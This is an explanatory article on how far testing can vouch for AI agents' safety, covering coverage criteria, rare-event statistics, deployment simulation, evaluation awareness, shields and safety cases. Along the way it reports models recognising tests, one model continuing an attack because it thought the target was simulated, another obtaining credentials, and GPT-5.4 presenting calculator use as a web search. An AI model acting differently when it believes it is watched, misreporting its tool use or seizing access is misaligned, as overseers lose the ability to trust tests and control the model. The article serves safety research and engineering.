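*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) finds no widely accepted standard for deciding when developers have tested an agent enough. It reports that developers choose for each project among edge cases, samples of trajectories, groups of similar queries and acceptable failure rates. The article is a perspective on the field, not a systematic survey. Several groups have proposed criteria to fill the gap it describes.

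*AgentAssay* (2026) gives a test suite five scores, for tools, paths, states, boundaries and models. The tool score is the share of available tools that the agent used at least once, so a suite in which it uses three of ten tools scores 0.30. One trivial call counts as much as many varied ones, so the boundary score separately measures the variety of inputs.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, start from the permissions that developers declare when several agents work together. Their criteria require tests to reach every agent, use every permitted combination of agent and tool, make every permitted handover between agents, and probe every forbidden combination of agent and tool. In ten systems, generated requests produced 45 of 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of 41 handovers. (The abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, which don't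 match the paper's own table.)

Forbidden combinations need more care, because the absence of a forbidden call doesn't show that the restriction was tested. If the office had a separate calendar assistant that must not delete backups, a thousand meeting requests without a deletion would not cover that restriction. Kahani and Bagherzadeh require explicit evidence, such as a recorded refusal or an attempted call. In their experiment, a language model had up to five attempts to write a request that would tempt an agent into each forbidden call, and it succeeded for 23 of 248 combinations. A lower number is better here, since a perfectly obedient agent would score zero. However, the evidence is limited because Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each evaluation only once, and another five attempts might have succeeded.

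*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) measures how much of an agent's written instructions its runs exercise. It breaks a skill, a reusable set of instructions for a type of task, into separate requirements. For example, one requirement is that the agent must use formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. A run covers this requirement if the agent adds calculated values, whether or not it uses formulas, and a separate verdict records whether it complied. On a public benchmark, runs from five combinations of agent and model covered only 39 to 46 per cent of the requirements on average. A language model labelled the runs, and its coverage labels matched human labels in 89 per cent of a sample.

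Like any list that developers write themselves, these criteria miss whatever nobody declared, such as a ban on deleting the last backup.

### Does a higher score find more failures?

The best evidence that test suites with higher line coverage detect more faults comes from the ordinary code in the harness. Xiong and colleagues put small artificial faults into the code that depends on the model's output and counted how many the developers' tests detected. The ten systems rank almost the same by line coverage as by faults detected, with only two neighbours swapped. The number of tests doesn't explain this. Kimi Code's 595 test files or cases covered 93 per cent of the lines and detected 71 per cent of the faults, while OpenClaw's 2,352 covered 57 per cent and detected 53 per cent.

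Part of this relationship is automatic, because a test can't detect a fault in code that it never runs. But the tests also missed about 26 per cent of the injected faults even though they ran the faulty code.

Xiong and colleagues also built a tool that generates tests for uncovered harness code. Its tests detected 43 of 250 past bugs in the systems, compared with 2 for the best existing tool, and it increased coverage more. But it was also designed to build more realistic test conditions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement in bug detection came from coverage.

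Less evidence supports the criteria that concern an agent's choices. Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the tools in one system return errors or malformed data, and the agents kept running. The relevant experiment would be to put faults into a system's declared structure and see whether the tests detect them, but they leave that to future work. Tan and colleagues show that their labels can help with repairs. When they emphasized the instructions an agent had violated and reran the failed tasks, an average of 16 per cent succeeded. That result doesn't show whether a suite with higher skill coverage exposes more failures. To find out, researchers could take an agent with known faults, build suites with different coverage scores but the same number of runs, and count the faults each suite exposes.

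## What do tests say about behaviour they never showed?

Suppose the office agent completes 3,000 test runs and never deletes the backup. If the runs are independent of one another and resemble those the agent will face in use, the tester can rule out a high deletion rate, but can't conclude that the agent will never delete the backup.

### The rule of three

As with repeated runs of a single test, n independent runs all miss a deletion of probability p with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the tests show at least one deletion is therefore

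1 − (1 − p)^n

For 3,000 runs, the formula gives:

| Deletion rate per run | Chance of seeing at least one deletion |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

The upper limit on the rate is the value of p at which n clean runs would have had only a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 1 in 1,000.

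The 95 per cent describes the method's reliability. An agent with a deletion rate above 1 in 1,000 has less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a deletion. The probability that this particular agent's rate is below the limit also depends on what the tester had reason to believe about the rate before the test.

An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 95 per cent chance of deleting the backup at least once in its next 3,000 runs, so a test campaign with no failures gives little assurance even about an equally long period of use. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure. If the developer changes the agent after a failure, the count starts again, unless there is good reason to think that the change did not affect the rest of the agent's behaviour.

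The 3,000 runs are weaker evidence if they repeat the same tasks. Suppose they consist of 30 tasks with 100 attempts at each. If some tasks lead to a deletion and others never do, the tester has had only 30 independent chances to pick a dangerous one. The upper limit on the share of dangerous tasks is then about 10 per cent.

This arithmetic became widely known through self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate, to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no worse. Smith (2018), in a mailing-list post titled *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes their estimate that 100 cars driving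 day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. The worst outcomes tend to need the most testing because they tend to be the rarest. Injuries are far more common than deaths. RAND, the institute that published the study, gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same method needs only about 4 million injury-free miles.

### The probability of everything not yet seen

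The rule of three applies to an event that the tester defined in advance. The event can be broad, such as "any harm that the monitor recognizes", but it can't include harm that the monitor would miss. The Good–Turing method instead estimates the total probability of all the kinds of behaviour that have not appeared yet, without requiring anyone to name them.

Suppose the tester sorts the 3,000 runs into kinds, according to which tools the agent used and in what order it first used them.

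| Times a kind appeared | Number of kinds | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 60 | 60 |
| Twice | 20 | 40 |
| 3 to 10 times | 20 | 100 |
| More than 10 times | 15 | 2,800 |
| **Total** | **115** | **3,000** |

The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of runs. Here it is 60/3,000, so there is about a 2 per cent chance that the next run will be of a new kind.

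If any one of the 3,000 runs had come last, it would have been the first of its kind only if no other run was of the same kind. This is true of exactly 60 runs. The order of independent runs doesn't matter, so the share of runs that would have been the first of their kind is a good estimate of the chance that the next run will be.

The two methods' results are compatible because they measure different things. Deletions probably occur in less than 0.1 per cent of runs, while behaviour of any kind not seen in the tests occurs in about 2 per cent. Most of this behaviour may be harmless, such as booking a meeting before reading a file. The 2 per cent estimate shows that the agent does things the tests haven't covered, but not how many of them are dangerous.

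The answer also depends on how the tester sorts the runs. If every transcript with different wording counts as its own kind, all 3,000 kinds appear once and the estimate is 100 per cent. If the only kinds are "filed the report" and "did not file the report", and both have appeared many times, the estimate is zero, even though the agent might delete something for the first time tomorrow. A useful classification must separate the behaviours that matter without treating every change of wording as a new kind.

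### Runs without an end

Each run of the office agent stops after 20 calls, so the tester always learns whether the agent deleted anything. This is harder to tell with an agent that runs indefinitely, because it could always delete something later.

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a system is to have some property by sampling its runs. If the property has a deadline, the tester needs only the sampled runs. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, explain why the runs aren't enough when there is no deadline. In their example, a system either reaches a goal, with probability 0.5, or starts moving back and forth between two other states, t and u. A log that shows only t and u doesn't rule out a very rare step from u to the goal. If that step exists, the system will eventually take it, so the probability of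 reaching the goal is 1 instead of 0.5. A rarer step could go unseen for longer, but it would change the probability by the same amount.

A known lower bound on the probabilities solves this problem. Suppose every possible step has a probability of at least 0.01. If one of the two states had an exit, the chance of missing it on 500 visits to that state would be at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. After about 500 visits to each state, the tester can stop the run and conclude with 99 per cent confidence that the system will never leave them. The method of Daca and colleagues looks for such closed groups of states during the run, and requires more visits each time a new candidate appears, which keeps the total chance of error small. It needs only the minimum probability, while earlier methods also needed the number of states or a map of the system.

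For systems in which an agent chooses between actions, *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) calculates how many visits each pair of state and action needs, using the same formula that ProbTest uses for repeated runs. To keep the chance of missing an exit below 1 per cent, the tester needs 459 visits to a pair if the minimum probability is 1 in 100, and about 4.6 million if it is one in a million. Brázdil and colleagues also give guarantees for systems that can only be sampled, but leave more efficient treatment of rare events to future work.

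An agent built on a language model doesn't fit these methods well, because it has no useful minimum probability and its states don't recur. The tester has to merge similar histories into a small number of states, and the guarantee depends on whether the merged histories lead to the same behaviour.

### Which goals can an agent learn from samples?

The same obstacle limits what a learner can achieve. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied agents whose goal is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". They asked for which formulas an algorithm is guaranteed, in every environment, to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The number of samples may grow at most polynomially with the numbers of states and actions and the precision required.

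They answer that this is possible exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that its truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. "The agent files the report within 20 steps" is finitary, but "the agent eventually files the report" and "the agent never deletes the backup" are not.

The proof uses two environments. In each, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The environments are identical except that the two actions are swapped, and the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

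Until it has seen a step to the goal or the trap, the agent can only guess, and its guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the environments. The chance of seeing no such step in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N. To keep the chance of failure below δ, the agent therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ at 5 per cent, this is 230 samples if p is 1 in 100 and about 2.3 million if p is 1 in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. The result holds even if a simulator lets the learner try any action in any state, so better exploration doesn't remove the problem.

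A deadline limits how much a rare step can matter. In a 20-step run, a step with probability one in a million affects the outcome at most about once in 50,000 runs, so a learner that misses it is still close to optimal. With no deadline, the agent keeps running until the rare step occurs, so choosing the wrong action eventually leads to the trap.

Yang and colleagues confirmed in experiments that several published algorithms needed more samples as p became smaller. They also list ways around the theorem. A developer can set a deadline, supply a minimum probability, or accept an algorithm that reports a range for its policy's success rate, even if that range is sometimes 0 to 100 per cent. The developer can also change the meaning of the goal, for instance by giving less weight to distant steps.

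### Forecasting from near misses

Counting deletions treats all clean runs alike, although some may have come much closer to a deletion than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will usually produce a harmless response, but the tester can sometimes read that probability directly from the model's output probabilities without waiting for a harmful response.

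The forecast concerns the most dangerous query among the many that users will send, and has four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to the number of queries in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

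A straight line on this scale means that −log p shrinks by the same factor for every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose that, among 1,000 test tasks, the office agent deletes the backup with probability 10^−4 on the most dangerous task and 10^−6 on the tenth most dangerous. Between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000, −log p (in base 10) falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. A line through just these two points gives the following forecast.

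| Number of tasks | Exponent | Deletion probability in the most dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | About 1 in 15 |

Even if the tester saw no deletions in the 1,000 tasks, the forecast is that a million tasks will include one in which the agent has a 1 in 15 chance of deleting the backup. The chance of at least one deletion across the million tasks is higher, because many less dangerous tasks add to it.

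Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In 72 per cent of cases the forecast was within a factor of ten of the result, and this rose to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

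In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one exact sentence of instructions. Calculating that sentence's probability takes little compute, but the result doesn't include other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or more responses per query and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether at least one query would produce the keyword in more than half of its responses.

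This considerably extended earlier work. According to Jones and colleagues, Wu and Hilton had estimated in 2024 how often a model would produce one particular token on artificially generated prompts. But even the newer method's predictions about the most dangerous query were checked only up to 90,000 queries, and extending the line to billions assumes that it keeps the same shape.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured how likely a model was to begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to predict the highest risk among 2,050 others, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too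 low.

They trace such errors to two assumptions: that the line stays straight far beyond the test data, and that the test set includes the kinds of query that will turn out to be most dangerous. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a harmful request, a million test prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in actual use will contain about 100. When the model's scores on ordinary prompts carry no information about its scores on these rare ones, a better forecasting formula can't help.

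Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split the data into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model so that the forecast from the test set matches the highest risks in the deployment. They apply the adjustment for a task only if it lowers that task's risk, which discourages the model from becoming predictable by becoming more dangerous. This reduced the squared forecast error on new tasks by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated grid with rare traps. Both tasks are artificial, and the training set still has to contain examples of the rare danger.

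### Making rare behaviour easier to find

Another approach is to sample rare behaviour more often and correct for the oversampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates unsafe versions of a model, samples harmful responses from them, and uses importance weights to estimate how often the original model would produce the same responses. This can estimate a very small probability with far fewer samples, but the estimate is for a given query, so the tester still has to know how often users will send such queries.

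*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose a tester wants to know how often random prompts make a model write an extremely long response. The tester sends 100 prompts, keeps the ten with the longest responses, and makes small changes to those ten to produce new prompts. A change is accepted only if the response is still at least as long as the shortest of the original ten responses. Each round raises the required length. If 20 of the 100 prompts reach the target length after three rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

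Eshra and colleagues tested this method on ten open models and two commercial ones, and it needed as few as 200 responses. But the prompts came from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into strings of tokens, not from users. The researchers state that the resulting probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use.

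### When testing and use differ

All these calculations apply to real use only if the tested runs follow the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and users may find new applications for it.

More tests cannot make up for a difference between the two settings. Let d be the largest difference between them in the probability of any event in a run. Since a deletion is one such event,

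deletion rate in use ≤ deletion rate in testing + d

With 3,000 clean runs and a d of 2 per cent, the upper limit on the rate in use is 2.1 per cent. With 3 million clean runs, it is 2.0001 per cent. The extra runs remove almost all the uncertainty about the test setting but barely lower the limit. If the disk is full in 1 per cent of real runs but never in testing, and the agent deletes the backup in half of the runs with a full disk, the true rate is 0.5 per cent, no matter how many test runs are clean. Reweighting the tests can correct for situations that are too rare in them, but not for situations that are missing.

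Developers can try to make d smaller by testing on real usage. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one method. The developer takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the model's last response from each, has a new model write a replacement, and counts the unwanted behaviour in the replacements. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues evaluated the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

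The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least that factor, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. Overall, it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, because many rates barely changed.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and the real software around the model. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

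The missed cases make up only 0.03 per cent of responses, so two settings can be very similar overall and still differ greatly in how often they produce a rare behaviour. A claim that deletions happen less than once in a million runs requires d to be below one in a million.

Deployment simulation is also limited by the rule of three. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For new kinds of misalignment, which an automated search has to discover first, the threshold set in advance was about 1 in 33,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

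For agents, the simulation has to reproduce the tools as well. OpenAI used 120,000 records of employees' work with a coding agent and had another language model imitate the tools' responses, so that irreversible actions weren't repeated on live systems. When the imitating model had access to the original files and a database of past tool responses, a model asked to distinguish simulated runs from real ones did little better than chance. An office agent could be tested this way on records of real office work, but the records would include a full disk only if one had occurred.

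### Can models tell that they are being tested?

A test can also differ from real use in ways that a model recognizes but its developers overlook. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a test or from someone with a practical need.

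A model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model tested scored highest. The study doesn't include later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. It builds on a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which reported scores of up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

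Models may partly be recognizing the style of the model that wrote the transcript. In one experiment, all the judges rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most typical of real use, whatever the task. Which model wrote the transcript explained about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings. That was enough to change the ranking of models, so Li and colleagues recommend comparing transcripts from the same family of models.

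OpenAI's results show how much the choice of test matters. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as evaluations, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones, and almost 100 per cent of traditional tests such as coding benchmarks. Being labelled as an evaluation is an event in the sense used above, so d is at least the difference between the labelling rates for tests and real conversations. For traditional tests that is about 0.95, which makes the upper limit on the rate in use almost meaningless. The close match for simulated conversations is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that d is small, because simulated and real conversations could differ in ways that the labels don't reflect.

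A model that can recognize a test doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge. *EvalDetectBench* asks models directly whether they are being tested, so its scores indicate how well they can recognize a test when prompted, assuming they answer honestly, but not how often they wonder about it unprompted. There is separate evidence that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed the internal signals associated with this awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, one model continued an attack because it believed the target was simulated.

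Suppose the office agent deletes the backup in 1 per cent of the runs it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 95 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real runs for tests, its deletion rate is 0.05 per cent in testing and 0.95 per cent in use. There is a 22 per cent chance that 3,000 test runs would show no deletions. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.1 per cent, less than a ninth of the true rate in use. More test runs would only measure the 0.05 per cent rate more precisely, and if the agent recognized every test, they would never show a deletion.

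## How should a safety argument state its coverage assumption?

Test results support a claim about an agent only under an assumption, such as a minimum probability or a match between testing and use. Developers who want other people to rely on the claim can state that assumption in a safety case. In 2024, Anthropic adopted AISI's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry much earlier, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

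### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose the claim is that the office agent will not delete the backup, and the evidence is 3,000 clean test runs. The developer has to explain why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the test runs resemble real use and the monitor would have noticed a deletion. The coverage assumption is part of this explanation. If the developer leaves the explanation out, the argument still depends on it, but nobody else can check it. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published template for attaching evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between.

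Coverage also matters when a developer divides a claim into parts. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through the case of a fictional robot company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. They allot half of that risk to harm involving human malice and split the rest equally between mistakes and scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues aims the company did not intend. Keeping each category within its limit supports the main claim only if every possible harm falls into one of the three. The limits don't account for any other harm, however good the evidence is for these categories.

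A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in a safety argument. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a language model reviewed a safety case for Baidu's Apollo self-driving software and generated the defeater that the operational test logs might not cover both the design and the operational scenarios. This coverage defeater is vague because it doesn't identify a missing scenario or an observation that would resolve the doubt.

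### Three arguments about one backup

A developer could argue in three quite different ways that the office agent will not delete the backup.

| Argument | Assumption | Supporting evidence | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers tried every situation on a stated list | The agent behaves alike in all situations that fit the same description, and any deletion it might make has at least a stated probability | Enough runs of every listed situation, plus runs that vary unlisted details without changing the result | A deletion in a situation that the list counts as tested |
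| Sampling limits the deletion rate | Test runs are independent and follow the same distribution as real use | Tasks drawn at random from real requests, and checks that the agent treats tests like real work | More deletions in use than the limit can explain, or a common type of request that testing left out |
| A checker blocks deletions | Every route to a deletion passes through the checker, which recognizes it | The agent's permissions, a map of the routes, and a refused attempt on each one | A deletion that bypassed the checker or that the checker allowed |

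The ten yes-or-no conditions used earlier for combination coverage give 1,024 situations. If testers run each situation 390 times and see no deletions in any of the 399,360 runs, they can state with 98 per cent confidence that the deletion rate is below 1 in 100 in every listed situation. A situation with a rate of 1 in 100 or higher would have had at most a 2 per cent chance of showing no deletions. The result doesn't cover conditions missing from the list, such as the wording of a disk warning.

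Sampling can only put an upper limit on how often deletions happen. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 runs, an office that runs the agent 200 times a day could still lose a backup every five days on average.

If the checker works and covers every route by which the agent could delete things, it doesn't matter whether testing has exercised the agent's tendency to do so. *guardscope* (2026) lists 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect and notes that a control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it sits. For example, a gateway in front of the harness can check the agent's tool requests but not a network connection that the agent's code opens directly.

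With blocking, the safety argument therefore has to cover the routes between the agent and the backup instead of the agent's choices. This is usually an improvement, because an engineer can look for routes by reading code and permissions, but nobody can list all the histories that might lead a language model to delete something.

### How a shield works

A shield is a checker that blocks forbidden actions before they take effect. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The simplest shield for the office agent refuses every call to the deletion tool. A better one also blocks actions that could lead to a state where the loss is unavoidable. Given a model of the office, an engineer can compute such a shield as follows.

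1. Mark every state in which the backup is gone.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no new states.
4. In each unmarked state, remove the actions that could lead to a marked state.

Suppose the storage software purges the backup once the disk is full. Step 2 marks "disk full" because the purge then happens whatever the agent does. It leaves "disk nearly full" unmarked because the agent could search its mail instead of writing a file. The shield therefore blocks writing when the disk is nearly full. If it blocked only the deletion tool, the agent could still lose the backup by saving a sales report that filled the disk.

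Every unmarked state still has at least one permitted action, so an agent that starts in an unmarked state can always continue without reaching a marked one. This guarantee holds for any policy, including one that testers have never observed. It needs no fairness assumption, which could not help prove a safety property.

Shields can make an agent less efficient. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a scripted planner that didn't know the rules needed a median of two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning when a shield enforced them. A smaller trial with a language model in place of the script showed that enforcement can also reduce efficiency in runs that would never have broken a rule.

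Blocking also can't make an agent do what it should. *MENTOR* (2026) compares shields partly by whether they track unfinished duties and stop the agent from ending its task while one remains. Such a shield could stop the office agent from finishing before it tells a manager about a failed backup, but the agent could still use its remaining calls on something else.

### Checking every state of a model

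Exhaustive verification examines every state that a model of the system can reach. Suppose the model of the office records disk space (available, nearly full or full), backups (none, one or several), the manager's approval (not requested, pending or granted) and whether the last write succeeded. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 states. With ten tools and at most two results per call, there are at most 1,080 possible steps.

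A model checker starts from the initial state, adds every state one step away, and continues until it finds nothing new. If it finds a state without a backup, it reports the steps that led there. Otherwise, the agent can never lose the backup in this model. The model lets the agent choose any tool at any time, so the proof doesn't depend on the probabilities of its choices.

The proof applies to the real office only if the model includes every relevant step that can happen there. If the engineer forgot to model the automatic purge, for example, the checker could prove that a shield on the deletion tool was enough.

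Barrett and colleagues recommend looking for simplifying assumptions in a safety argument and asking whether each is "true enough" for the decision being made. They examined four from a Google DeepMind safety case, including the assumption that oversight works as well on AI systems as on people, and found that none was true enough.

### Forbidden effects and permitted combinations

A shield or a proof can protect only against harms that someone has described. A rule against using the deletion tool doesn't stop the office agent from overwriting the backup with an empty file. Forbidding an effect, such as making the backup impossible to restore, is safer than forbidding a tool, but the engineer then has to work out which calls can have that effect.

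Permitted actions can also do harm in combination, as when the office agent queries the customer database, writes a file and mails it to a stranger. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine that can check rules about sequences of actions. One rule forbids uploading a file that the agent copied from a protected file and has not rewritten since. The engine can track this directly if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying. In a general-purpose command line, each action is a string of text, so the rule can only approximate what its author meant.

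*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which tracks how events depend on one another, even across several agents. This helps when one agent reads the database and another sends the mail. But someone still has to write a rule that covers the harmful combination. A rule about copied files would not stop the office agent from typing the customers' names into a message.

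### A coverage statement for the office agent

A coverage assumption must be stated specifically enough for someone else to tell when it no longer applies. The following statement combines sampling with a block. The office has one backup, and the storage server denies the agent's account permission to change it.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027, the agent will try to destroy the backup in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, and the server will refuse every attempt made from the agent's account. |
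| System | Model version 4 and harness version 2, with ten tools, temperature 1, no truncation and at most 20 calls per run. |
| Action set | Any call, with any arguments, that would make the backup impossible to restore if the server carried it out. This includes overwriting it. |
| Contexts | Staff requests like those of October 2026, with free disk space or a full disk. The statement does not cover deliberate attacks. |
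| Chooser | The agent chooses every call. Testers draw the requests at random and set the state of the disk. A script plays the manager and approves everything. |
| Floor and deadline | The testers assume no minimum probability for any call. If the rate of attempts were 1 in 1,000 or more in either disk state, the tests would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of showing one. The statement expires on 31 January. |
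| Evidence | 3,000 independent runs with free space and 3,000 with a full disk, without an attempt. The server refused trial deletions from the agent's account through every tool that can reach it and through a direct connection. |
| Changes that void it | Someone adds a tool, retrains or replaces the model, or changes the harness, sampling settings or permissions. Staff start using the agent for a new kind of work. The server allows an attempt, or the agent makes 30 attempts within the three months. |

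The limit applies separately to each disk state, so it still holds if the disk fills up more often than it did in October. At 200 runs a day, the office will run the agent about 18,000 times before the statement expires. An agent at the limit would try to destroy the backup about 18 times in those runs, so the server has to refuse these attempts.

The statement still assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in use, and the limit of 30 attempts is a check on this. An agent whose real rate was 1 in 1,000 would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of making that many attempts. But the refusals are not evidence about other accounts. If the agent obtained an administrator's password, much as a model obtained credentials in one of the incidents Anthropic investigated, the statement would no longer apply.

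### What standards and developers state

Two standards for automated driving require the developer to argue that coverage is adequate. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading an unusual road. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer's task is to reduce the hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. UL 4600 requires a safety case that defines the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Neither standard sets a universal number of test miles or scenarios that would be enough, so the developer has to choose a target and justify it.

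Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. The case relied on tests of stealth and situational awareness (the model's knowledge of its own circumstances). In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praise its clear structure but find that it leaves much of its scope undefined. It doesn't specify whether the system includes tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" extends to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

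The external reviewers also find that the tests moderately support the claim that the model does badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in use. In the model card, the document published with the model, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, any model it develops before the next regular round of testing is also below the dangerous level. The reviewers recommend that such a safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

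OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines recommend using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the sandbox and find gaps. They also recommend tracking how often models recognize that they are being tested, with thresholds for blocking a run. The guidelines don't extend to deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

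*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜淑情 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process. A second team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI has to activate a plan to pause all affected runs. This requirement resembles the last row of the office agent's statement. The guidelines also call for monitoring with high recall, which means catching a large share of known kinds of misbehaviour. Neither article gives a required percentage, and even perfect recall on the known kinds would not show how many other kinds there are.

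OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had added safety cases to its process and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. Its monitoring rules came closer to a full coverage statement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), they applied to all reinforcement learning training and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaced. The rules give a scope and a deadline for monitoring, but they don't cover which actions testers have exercised.

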